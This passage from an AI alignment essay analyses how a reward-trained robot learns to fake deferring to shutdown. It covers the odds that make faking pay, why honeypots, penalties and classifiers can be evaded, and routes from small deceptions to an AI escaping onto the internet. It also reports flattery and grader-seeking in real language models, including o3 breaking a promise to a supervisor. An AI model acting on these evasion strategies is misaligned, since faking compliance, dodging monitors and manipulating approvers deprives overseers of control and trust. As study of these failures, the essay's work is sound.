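A small example shows how training could produce this preference. Let D be 1 when the robot really stops and 0 when it does not, and let S be 1 when the sensors register a stop. The value function gives each a weight and adds them up:

V = w_D · D + w_S · S

After each case, the weight of every feature that was present changes by α · (r − V). This is the earlier update rule without the term for later reward.

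At first the robot is not yet skilled enough to pretend, so D and S always occur together, and each stop earns a reward of 9. Both weights start at 0 and receive identical corrections, so they settle at 4.5 each. The robot now places some value on really stopping, even though nothing in the reward distinguishes D from S.

Then two new kinds of case turn up. Sometimes the robot goes on sorting with its second pair of arms in the next room, so only S is present and the reward is 9. At other times it really stops but takes five seconds to put down a heavy part, so only D is present and the reward is 0. The value function predicts 4.5 both times. The errors are +4.5 and −4.5, and with α at 0.1 the weights move to 4.95 for S and 4.05 for D. Further rounds, each with one case of both kinds, continue the shift:

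| Rounds | Weight of S | Weight of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 4.95 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 7.43 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 8.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 8.98 | 0.02 |

The weight of S approaches 9 and the weight of D approaches 0. Ordinary stops don't prevent this, because the two weights still add up to 9 and the prediction for an ordinary stop is still correct. Fakes among the ordinary stops are enough to cause the shift without the other kind of exception, because S then has to be worth 9 by itself, which leaves nothing for D. If fakes are rare, the shift still happens, but more slowly. With one fake in every hundred stops, the weight of D takes about 1,400 stops to fall by half.

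A robot that can tell real stops from fake ones well enough to predict what happens to the parts can also learn to value them differently, so their similarity may not preserve the value of real stopping. This reasoning follows Byrnes's argument about empathy in *Against empathy-by-default*. Beren Millidge has proposed that empathy arises because one's own happiness and another person's have similar representations in the brain, so value spills over from one to the other. Byrnes disagrees, pointing out that tofu looks like feta, but liking one does not make an adult like the other. A child who has only had tofu may expect to enjoy feta, but tasting it replaces that expectation.

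The example may favor Byrnes's argument more than a realistic case would, because S predicts the reward perfectly. If a third of the fakes earned nothing and the three kinds of case were equally common, the best fit would give D a weight of 1. But a richer value function could distinguish the fakes that work from those that fail, and D would lose its advantage again.

#### What the robot ends up wanting

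The robot will come to want whatever its world model treats as the cause of the reward, as with the programmer's smile. It need not think about sensors, even though S has a weight of 9. If it watches the programmer reach for a reward button, it will want the button pressed.

The optimist in *Self-dialogue* therefore proposes hiding the feedback. The programmers would pause the system, score its work and deliver the reward as it resumed, so that the system credited the reward to the work itself. The pessimist accepts that this helps. They agree that the agent could care about human feedback explicitly or implicitly, but could not plausibly be indifferent to it. In the implicit case, which they consider the best available, the agent might dislike cheating that other people could recognize, without thinking about getting caught, but it would still have no objection to cheating that nobody could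 recognize.

Other researchers also doubt that one can infer a motive from a reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* lists rival predictions, including that AIs will pursue reward itself, acquire a patchwork of context-specific habits, or develop an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these motives can lead to behavior that training reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The arithmetic for D and S doesn't show which motive the robot will have, so it supports the prediction that the robot will accept fakes more strongly than any prediction about why.

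### Which goal the agent learns first

Byrnes doubts that a preference for simple rules would keep the robot following "stop when told" rather than the more complex "stop when told unless nobody would notice." He points out that today's systems already learn rules with exceptions. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. He thinks simplicity can decide between rules when there is no evidence, but this agent will have seen for itself that sneaky rule-breaking benefits it.

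That answers the claim that simplicity protects the intended goal forever. But a robot could still learn the intended goal first, and the order could matter. A robot that already valued real stopping could refuse to fake it even once, much as a person refuses an addictive drug, so that the reward never changes what it wants. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration.

The pessimist in *Self-dialogue* doubts that this would work, because false deference has no obvious starting point. There is no clear line between flattery and manipulation, or between leaving out a trivial detail and covering one's tracks. The robot might also discover a way to fake deference by accident, or do much of its learning before it is clever enough to protect its goals. And if it has learned a bad goal first, it will use the same foresight to protect that goal from correction.

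Byrnes suspects that the agent learns the bad goal first. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that coming across as honest is easier to learn than honesty, because how you come across helps predict how the other person will react a moment later. This is plausible for conversation, but he offers no measurements. Halting may be different, because a clumsy robot can easily stop its arms before it can convincingly fake a halt. Which goal the agent learns first probably depends on the behavior and on how early the agent becomes good at modeling people.

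In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that this problem is not overfitting. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data and does badly on new data, whereas a value function with weights of 9 and 0 will go on predicting the programmer's reward correctly. The usual remedies for overfitting, known as regularization, include weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and stopping training early. Weight decay makes little difference here. If the three kinds of case are equally common and the penalty is a tenth of the sum of the squared weights, S ends up at about 8.4 and D at about 0.3. Stopping training early could preserve more of D, but it would also prevent the robot from learning to value anything new, and Byrnes thinks more selective ways of halting updates have other problems.

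### How a search finds fakes

The optimist in *Self-dialogue* makes a good point that the planner searches for plans the value function rates highly, not for errors in the reward code, so it is unclear why it would find those errors.

The pessimist answers that the robot can find ways to trigger the detectors without deferring, even if it isn't looking for them. Suppose the robot aims for X, the outcome it currently likes best. Because the world is complicated, it gets X + ε, where ε is a small random deviation. If the reward is higher there, the value function changes, and the robot aims for X + ε the next time and again gets a slightly different outcome. With enough repetition, the robot moves toward whatever the reward code scores highest. Byrnes illustrates this with an AI that likes movies of happy people because they trigger its reward. It starts editing movies and finds that certain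 strange textures are wonderful to watch on a loop, because they fool a classifier in the reward function.

Foresight makes the process faster. Once S has a high weight, the planner can use the world model to predict whether an untried fake would make the sensors register a stop. The first attempt may then succeed, leaving the programmer no earlier, clumsier version to catch and correct.

She could try to keep the robot too ignorant of its situation to think of such plans. Byrnes agrees that this works in principle, but he doubts that such a limited system could do much to protect the world from other AIs without those limits.

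### When pretending beats stopping

Suppose the weights have reached 9 and 0, and the programmer says "stop" with ten parts left. Finishing the tray is worth another 5. If the robot really stops, it gets 9. If it pretends and she does not notice, it gets 14. If she catches it, it gets −20. Writing q for the chance that she catches it:

V(pretend) = 14 · (1 − q) − 20 · q = 14 − 34q

At a 5 percent chance of being caught, faking deference is worth 12.3, compared with 9 for deferring. Faking is worth more whenever q is below 5/34, or about 14.7 percent. Before the weights shifted, an uncaught fake would have earned 4.5 for S plus 5 for the parts, so faking would have been worth more only when q was below about 1.7 percent. Training on a few uncaught fakes therefore makes the robot willing to take a much larger risk.

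A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero. With a penalty of −100, the threshold falls to 5/114, or about 4.4 percent. Getting it down to one in a thousand takes a penalty of almost −5,000. The threshold also rises if the work becomes more valuable. If finishing the job were worth 500 instead of 5, then even with the −100 penalty, pretending would have the higher expected reward until the chance of being caught reached about 82 percent.

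Heavy penalties also fall on the innocent. Suppose the programmer wrongly accuses the robot in 5 percent of its honest stops:

| Penalty | Threshold with no false accusations | Threshold with 5% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 14.7% | 19.0% |
| −100 | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| −1,000 | 0.5% | 5.5% |

No penalty, however large, can lower the values in the right-hand column below 5 percent, because if honest stopping carries a 5 percent risk of punishment, a fake with a smaller risk is safer.

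A planner can also choose among different ways of pretending to defer. Most might carry a 30 percent risk, but the robot needs only one whose risk falls below the threshold, and a better search is more likely to find it.

#### Traps that look like opportunities

The programmer can raise the robot's estimate of q with honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave while she secretly watches. Byrnes recommends using them as a check. He accepts that they could deter an AI that cannot tell a trap from a real chance, though he expects very powerful AIs to tell the difference. But he denies that honeypots would stop an AI from wanting to misbehave. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave, and will do so if a riot kills the guards and a bus is waiting to take everyone abroad.

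In Byrnes's analogy, someone who buys a bad scone still believes that good scones exist and looks more carefully the next time. Similarly, a robot that falls for a honeypot learns that this kind of rule-breaking gets caught. It updates its estimate of q but still expects to get 14 from a successful fake.

The prison comparison is not quite fair, because the man wanted freedom before he arrived, whereas the robot's taste for faking has to come from training. If honeypots caught every fake from the start, the weight of S might never rise. The optimist similarly suggests using honeypots early, while the agent is too weak to recognize them, and relying on self-protection later. The pessimist replies that the programmers would have to catch every kind of undeserved approval in that early period, including ordinary flattery. That would be a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't show that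 honeypots cannot shape what an agent wants.

### From a faked stop to an escape

Byrnes's standard example of scheming is an AI in a lab that would want to send a secret copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power by any means necessary. He argues that the copy would help with almost anything the reward had taught the AI to want. For example, if the AI wanted to write great scientific papers, the copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters. He admits that the argument is not conclusive, since training does not usually find the highest-scoring behavior possible.

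Shah questioned the step from small fakes to large ones, arguing that training rewards an AI for what it does over a limited period, so seeking power should become attractive only if it leads to reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that people have no such limit. They imagine consequences decades away and find them good or bad. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the training period itself to grow to a year or even ten, because valuable jobs take that long.

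Shah favors a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), in which the AI learns only from short-term results and an overseer's judgment of whether each step is leading toward a good outcome. Byrnes rejects it mainly because he thinks an AI trained this way would not be capable enough. Shah also told Byrnes that his argument supported "this might happen" more than "this is doomed."

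Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that the AI would love to escape if it were confident of not getting caught. He compared it to a small boy who enjoys being high up on a play structure and says he would like to go to outer space. The boy means it, though he can't get there, and to keep him from ever wanting it, you would have to stop him from climbing anything. The comparison makes it believable that small successes could grow into a large ambition, but it doesn't show that they must, since many children who climb trees have no wish to be astronauts. Shah's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

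### Four ways to earn the signal

A robot can earn the deference reward falsely in several ways, and some do more damage than others.

The robot can appear to defer by stopping only what the sensors cover and continuing elsewhere, or by waiting until the programmer leaves before it continues. This deceives her, but her judgment and instruments still work, so she can correct the robot if she finds out.

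The robot can also influence her. Under the programmer's reward, stopping earns 9 and finishing the tray earns only 5, so the robot does better when she interrupts it and has a reason to look as if it needs interrupting. With frequent false accusations and a penalty above about 71, the robot would instead do better if she never said "stop". *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes an extreme hypothetical case in which an AI gets good feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who provide it.

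If several people can trigger the detectors, the robot can choose among them. Even with a classifier that recognizes authorized people, it might arrange to take orders from whichever authorized person is easiest to please.

Finally, it can act on the signal itself, by interfering with the camera or the stored score. *Self-dialogue* gives some reason to hope that a robot won't do this. A robot could value the score that the current procedure would give, or whatever score the procedure eventually outputs, even after tampering. Only the second gives it a reason to tamper. Both make the same predictions until the first tampering, so earlier training cannot determine which one the robot learns.

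### Approval now and approval later

The programmer might hope to limit the damage by choosing when approval counts. Suppose she asks for a plan to reorganize the workshop. If the AI wants her approval now, its best plan is one that sounds good to her this afternoon. The AI loses nothing if the plan fails next month, so it has a reason to flatter her and hide the weak points. Byrnes notes that experts on AI alignment constantly disagree, so an incorrect plan can clearly convince intelligent people.

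If the AI wants her to approve eventually, a flattering plan that fails is no longer good enough. But the AI has a reason to control everything that could affect her final opinion, including her. It could get her approval by doing excellent work, or by gaining power over her and changing what she approves of. A longer planning horizon gives it more time for the second approach and makes the power more useful.

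Flattery, which language models already display, seems much less dangerous. Arbital's *Act based agents*, from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, defends designs that aim at what users want in the short term. An AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that its user would not approve of being killed, so she would survive even quite large errors in its model of her. This is an advantage, but it protects her only against things she would notice and object to. The pessimist in *Self-dialogue* also worries that an AI that wants people to seem pleased could end up forcing them to say they are.

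It also matters which version of the programmer judges the plan. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes uses a comparison from Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximize the output of its own goal function will edit the function to raise that output. An agent that judges plans by its current function will reject the edit, because it does nothing for the agent's current goals. Likewise, an agent that wants a high rating from the programmer may manipulate her, but one that asks what she would think of the plan today will reject brainwashing, because today she would be horrified.

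Demski identified two problems with this. A person cannot inspect every plan, since even one human considers millions a year, and the AI's plans would use concepts she could not understand. The AI would therefore need a learned imitation of her, which might be wrong in just the cases that matter. The imitation would also be limited to her knowledge, so it could not judge a plan based on physics she had never heard of. Byrnes finds the idea promising but has no complete design for it.

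### Patching one exploit at a time

Programmers usually deal with bad behavior by finding it and penalizing it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why they may have to keep adding penalties indefinitely. If an AI ranks plan X highest and the programmers penalize X, its next choice is likely to be the most similar plan that the penalty does not cover.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, so it starts to design a new drug. They ban it from forcing any drug on anyone, so it plans to pay people to do so instead. After several more patches, it goes back to helping landladies with the garbage, and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering human brains directly, it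 is too capable for anyone to edit.

This pattern requires an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal, a setting with too many options to list, and programmers who cannot define exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe has so few options that one can forbid the center square without worrying about near-equivalents. Chess has too many positions to list, but a program can recognize checkmate exactly. The workshop meets all three conditions, so if the programmer penalizes movement in the next room, the robot may get another machine to sort the parts.

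Christiano replied that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions one by one, because the approach looks hopeless. He took the problem as a reason to avoid such designs. Another contributor suspected that the approval-based agents Christiano preferred would also turn out to maximize something once someone worked out the details. Christiano's point limits what the example shows about AI in general, but it does not help the programmer, whose reward is a stand-in for something she cannot define.

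Byrnes adds that patching removes the failures people can see. Companies have strong reasons to fix an AI that tells obvious lies, and they know how. They are much less likely to fix behavior that looks fine, so an AI's visible behavior could steadily improve while it waits for an opportunity.

The programmer could replace her patches with a classifier trained on many examples of real and false deference. Byrnes expects the robot to find inputs that the classifier scores absurdly, as trained classifiers often do with unfamiliar inputs. The programmer could penalize unfamiliar plans, but this would also discourage the new ideas she wants from the robot.

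One commenter on his essay considers this problem solved in statistics, and proposes that the reward function estimate its uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from each score. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one would shrink as the agent safely investigated a new idea and learned more. This is a good way to handle plans that look strange, but it helps less with fakes that look ordinary, because a convincing imitation of a stop wouldn't raise the classifier's uncertainty.

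### Whether caution would be enough

In the choice between stopping and pretending, the robot cared only about averages. A risk-averse robot would give more weight to the −20. Economists often model this with a utility function such as:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/a)

Lowering *a* makes the robot more cautious. With *a* at 10, the robot pretends only if the chance of getting caught is below about 2.2 percent, compared with 14.7 percent before. With *a* at 5, the threshold is about 0.2 percent. Caution therefore deters pretending more than the −100 penalty did, but the robot still pretends if the chance of getting caught is low enough.

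Byrnes considers risk aversion very different from niceness. He expects a ruthless AI that fears getting caught to wait until it has a really good plan. He also examines his own honesty, which he first attributed to picturing the shame of getting caught. He then noticed that he worries about lying even when the other person would hardly mind, and that he readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares about being honest and correct. A robot that stops only because pretending is too risky is not deferring, since it would disobey once the risk was low enough.

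A planner that triggers the detectors without deferring might still be safe enough to be useful. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed training AIs to be risk-averse, and a commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* defended the idea. Such an AI would prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over, even if its other goals were bad.

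Byrnes answered with an example in which a company asks a risk-averse AI how to stop a rival's dangerous AI. If the company's AI rebels, it has a 50 percent chance of getting everything it wants and a 50 percent chance of disaster. If it gives honest advice, people might follow the advice and avert the disaster. The AI would rather get everything it wants than merely survive with its $500 payment, so however cautious it is, rebelling is the better option unless honest advice has more than a 50 percent chance of averting the disaster. It could also give flattering but useless advice, collect the $500 and face the disaster later. An AI that wants a sure $500 enough not to rebel might find this the most attractive option.

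The example shows that caution does not guarantee honesty, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 50 percent chance that rebellion succeeds. If that chance were only 10 percent, the AI could prefer honest advice at a much lower X, especially if it gained little from having everything instead of enough. The commenter also objected that Byrnes had left out options that a cautious AI should prefer to rebellion because they would almost certainly succeed and would reduce the danger substantially. Byrnes doubts that such options exist, because he thinks protecting the world from a rogue AI is very hard.

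## Evidence from animals, people and language models

No one has built a brain-like AGI, so no one can check whether its planner would learn to fool its detectors. The nearest evidence comes from animals with hardwired detectors, from people, who can also plan around their drives, and from language models trained on human approval or automatic scores.

### Birds that prefer a fake

A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed wild chicks model gull heads. The chicks pecked at a head with no spot about a quarter as often as at one with a red spot. He and A. C. Perdeck then tried a thin red rod with three white bands near the tip, which looked nothing like a gull. Chicks pecked at it 26 percent more often than at a realistic three-dimensional head. Biologists call an exaggerated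 fake like this a supernormal stimulus.

In Tinbergen's original tests, the chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one, so his color results were less clear than textbooks suggest. He suspected that the chicks had grown used to the red-spotted head, which he had shown far more often than the others, and he adjusted his numbers to account for this. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the work in 2009 with both his design and a balanced one, and their results supported his explanation.

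The rod matters more to the programmer than the spot because it shows that a detector may respond most strongly to something other than what it is supposed to detect. Her smile detector might score a cartoon grin higher than any real face in the workshop.

Cuckoos exploit this sort of weakness. A common cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest throws out the other eggs and chicks, then needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers. To find out how it gets that food, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble in 1998 temporarily replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick about as big as a cuckoo. The warblers brought it less food than they would bring a cuckoo. When the researchers played a cuckoo's begging calls beside the nest, the warblers fed the substitute as much as a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole brood of warblers worked too, so the cuckoo's rapid call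 apparently makes one chick sound like several.

The chick of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, uses a visual trick. It displays a yellow patch of skin under each wing beside its open yellow mouth. Foster parents sometimes try to put food into a patch. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda painted the patches dark and reported in 2005 that the parents then brought less food.

These birds were all fooled by signals they did not create. Tinbergen made the rod, and natural selection shaped the cuckoo's call over many generations, to the warblers' detriment. A gull chick that pecks at a rod has not searched for a better one. The experiments therefore support the premise that a crude signal can occur without the thing it stands for, but not the premise that a planner will search for ways to produce that signal.

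Detectors can also improve through learning. Jack Hailman found that within about a week, laughing gull chicks come to prefer models that resemble their parents, much as a short-term predictor might refine a crude detector. Natural selection can also improve detectors, but slowly. In Australia, Naomi Langmore and colleagues found that superb fairy-wrens abandon about four in ten of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks in their nests but fail to detect the rest.

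### People who dodge their own drives

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes how people get around the drive behind compassion, which he calls Sympathy Reward. Someone who sees a friend in pain can feel better by helping, but she can also stop the drive from firing by thinking about something else, or by looking at his injuries instead of his face, so that he hardly registers as a person. She can also come to see him as an enemy, as unimportant, or as doing fine. Byrnes thinks motivated reasoning leads people to do all of these, and he explains dehumanization this way.

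Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang observed something similar in a 2007 experiment. Students chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 and taking $5 would give the stranger $5, 74 percent took $5. In another version, the screen hid the stranger's payments until the student clicked a button, and 44 percent never clicked it even though it was free.

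People may avoid empathy because it takes effort, as well as because it is distressing. In 11 studies with 1,204 participants, Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2019) had people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. One deck asked them to feel what a person in a photograph was feeling, and the other asked them only to describe the person. Participants chose the empathy deck about 35 percent of the time, and avoided it even when the people in the photographs looked happy. They said that empathy took effort, and the avoidance disappeared when the researchers told them they were good at empathizing. These results support Byrnes's claim that people avoid empathy, but suggest that they often do so to save effort rather than to escape pain.

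People also avoid disapproval, and some will pay to do so. Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave people $10 to divide with a stranger, then offered them $9 to leave without the stranger ever learning about the game. About a third took the $9. They could have kept the full $10, so they gave up a dollar only to keep the stranger from finding out. When the stranger was not going to find out anyway, almost nobody paid to leave.

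People can also find substitutes for real approval. Byrnes thinks a typical person may get a faint reward from imagined approval thousands of times a day. When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his essays, he feels a strong urge to reread it, which he attributes to picturing that person enjoying each paragraph. People can change their audience, too. Someone whose friends dislike her hobby can find new friends, and a powerful person can hire flatterers.

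#### Why most people do not live this way

People earn a surprising amount of approval honestly, given how many substitutes are available. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies in which people could lie for money, for example by rolling a die in private and reporting the number that determined their pay. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people did this mainly because they wanted to be honest and to be seen as honest. In terms of the robot example, people put some weight on both D and S.

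Byrnes's explanation is that the feelings tied to human approval do not depend entirely on getting caught. If you sit on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, you stay nervous even though you know it can't get out. He thinks cheating a friend feels bad in the same way, even if you are sure the friend will never know, because it resembles earlier times when cheating was discovered. He also suggests that people keep paying attention to a suffering friend partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and partly because of love and an anxiety that is hard to ignore.

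Other reasons have more to do with the limits on what people can do. Imagined praise is weaker than real praise. Friends know each other for years and share what they notice, and nobody can rewire their own hypothalamus. An AGI might not have these limits. It could talk to each person separately, model them better than they model it, and perhaps edit its own code. Human honesty is good evidence that a reward function can produce more than a wish to look honest, but weaker evidence that such honesty would survive a large gain in power.

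### Flattery in language models

Companies have already trained AI systems on approval. They collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use reinforcement learning to raise the first model's predicted ratings. In an early experiment in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

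Flattery is the usual failure in chatbots. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. It blamed several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

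Models continued to flatter users after that update. In October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted those models more, so training on their ratings would have rewarded more flattery.

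Other training can counteract it. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility into a model's usual training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered flattery, deception, cheating and health advice. It also became harder to corrupt with hostile prompts. This is encouraging, but a model that had learned to look good to whoever was scoring it might also improve on many of these benchmarks.

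A model may flatter users without planning anything. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist's distinction between reflexes and goal-seeking. A model with a habit of writing like clickbait may keep doing it after a user has complained a hundred times, which a skilled approval-seeker would not do. Much flattery may also be a reflex, more like a gull chick's peck than a robot moving its work to the next room.

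### Testing whether a model works for its grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to serve the developers behaves just like one that aims for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

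Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks that presented a false preference as fact. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers some feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was:

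gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and leadership does not) − (rate of f when leadership prefers f and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences must conflict, because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too and follow it to help them.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and to the original model's tendency to favor the grader.

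They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run that trained for ability without safety training. The invented documents described conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law over three harmless matters of coding style. Testing every pairing in both directions required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

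On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The outcomes of conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved keeping a promise, but mixed on ordinary programming exercises and ethical dilemmas.

Coding style is trivial, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

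| Checkpoint | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models behind the 9 percent figure had learned that leadership wanted the task finished. Keeping the promise looks like good behavior, but it meant siding with the grader against leadership, just as the other copy did by breaking it. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so it may already have assumed that the grader wanted results. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

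Of this evidence, the promise test is closest to the programmer's problem. A supervisor sets a limit that gets in the way of the work, and whether the model obeys it depends largely on what the model believes will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, includes a simpler case. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

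The measure also rose in models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat for reward. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Someone reading a model's reasoning might miss some of this behavior. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent.

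The study does not show why o3 sided with the grader. The model might value a high score in itself, or might seek one to keep further training from changing some other goal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, but did not find the effect. Such training therefore does not always make a model side more with its grader.

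Reward-seeking may also stay limited to certain settings. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the most cheatable tasks they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

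### Why varied training might make this worse

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track how traits change under natural selection. In its simplest form:

ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄

Here T is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it, and ΔT is the change in the trait's share of all responses. Training multiplies a response's frequency by w, and the average of w is w̄. The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with the trait tend to have a higher w. Suppose 20 percent of answers are flattering, and training multiplies their frequency by 1.2 and that of the other answers by 0.95. Then w̄ is 1, the covariance is 0.04, and the share of flattering answers rises to 24 percent. This could happen even if the raters cared only about clarity, as long as the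 flattering answers tended to be clearer.

A small simulation in the same paper behaved as the equation predicts. The reward depended only on a response's quality, but a separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. If no response had the trait at the start, it never appeared.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader will reward helps almost everywhere, while deleting a failing test helps only in programming tasks that have tests. *Physics of RL* proposes the same effect from a toy model, in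 which reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

When the programmer's robot learned to stop only for her, the obvious remedy was to train it with more people giving the order. This would probably fix that mistake, but a robot that had learned "do whatever scores well" would also pass the new training. If the prediction is right, the added variety might make the robot more likely to learn this.

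### How language models differ from a brain-like AGI

Byrnes discounts the good behavior of chatbots because it comes from imitating human text. But chatbots may also have picked up flattery and the idea of a grader from that text, before any grader scored them. A brain-like AGI could learn about graders from experience or reading, but it would not begin by imitating people. The o3 results may therefore overstate how quickly such an AGI would start to think about its grader.

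Language models also have no Steering Subsystem. A grader scores them during training, but no hardwired circuit computes a reward while they answer users. When an o3 checkpoint tries to please a grader in a test, it acts on a belief about a score it may never receive. In the brain-like design, the reward code would keep running, and every successful fake would keep changing the value function. The Claude model that cheated only on graded tasks could behave well elsewhere, but almost everything a brain-like agent did would be graded. The programmer could also keep correcting the agent after training ended, but only for the fakes she noticed.

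## Rewarding the agent's own thoughts of deferring

The robot can distinguish a real stop from a good fake, even though the programmer's sensors can't. A robot that fakes a stop and keeps sorting in the next room has to plan this, so its world model must at some point represent both that the sorting continues and that the programmer believes the robot has stopped. Reward code with access to those concepts could penalize the plan even if every sensor registered a stop.

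### What makes a reward thought-based

A behaviorist reward is r = R(x), where x covers everything the agent does and all that happens around it. A thought-based reward is r = R(x, c), where c lists how active each of the agent's concepts is. Two robots that do the same things in identical workshops always earn the same behaviorist reward, but their thought-based rewards can differ.

The programmer's original rule already depended partly on the robot's thoughts if it used a readout for pleasure instead of a smile detector. But that readout covered only what the robot thought she was feeling. The rule still relied on the microphone and the motors to assess the stop itself.

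Thought-based rewards are rare in reinforcement learning textbooks. The standard example, which Byrnes gives in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, is curiosity, an extra reward for encountering something new. Novelty depends on what the agent already knows, so a second visit to a room earns less than the first even if the agent does the same things there.

Curiosity also shows that a thought-based reward can be unsafe. Nothing in it favors people, and a curious robot has an extra reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't discover anything while it is off. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that curiosity makes misalignment worse. He considers thought-based rewards necessary but not sufficient for aligning an AGI that learns from reward, so safety depends heavily on which thoughts earn the reward.

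### How a bare thought earns reward

People often get reward from a thought alone. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes imagines that someone important made a confusing remark to you an hour ago, and you only now realize it was a compliment. You feel good at once, though nothing around you has changed.

He explains the mechanism using a spider as an example. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in view and make its firing unpleasant, but it cannot build one for having reason to believe that a spider is nearby and out of sight, which is also dangerous. However, the two situations share many concepts, which the brain can use.

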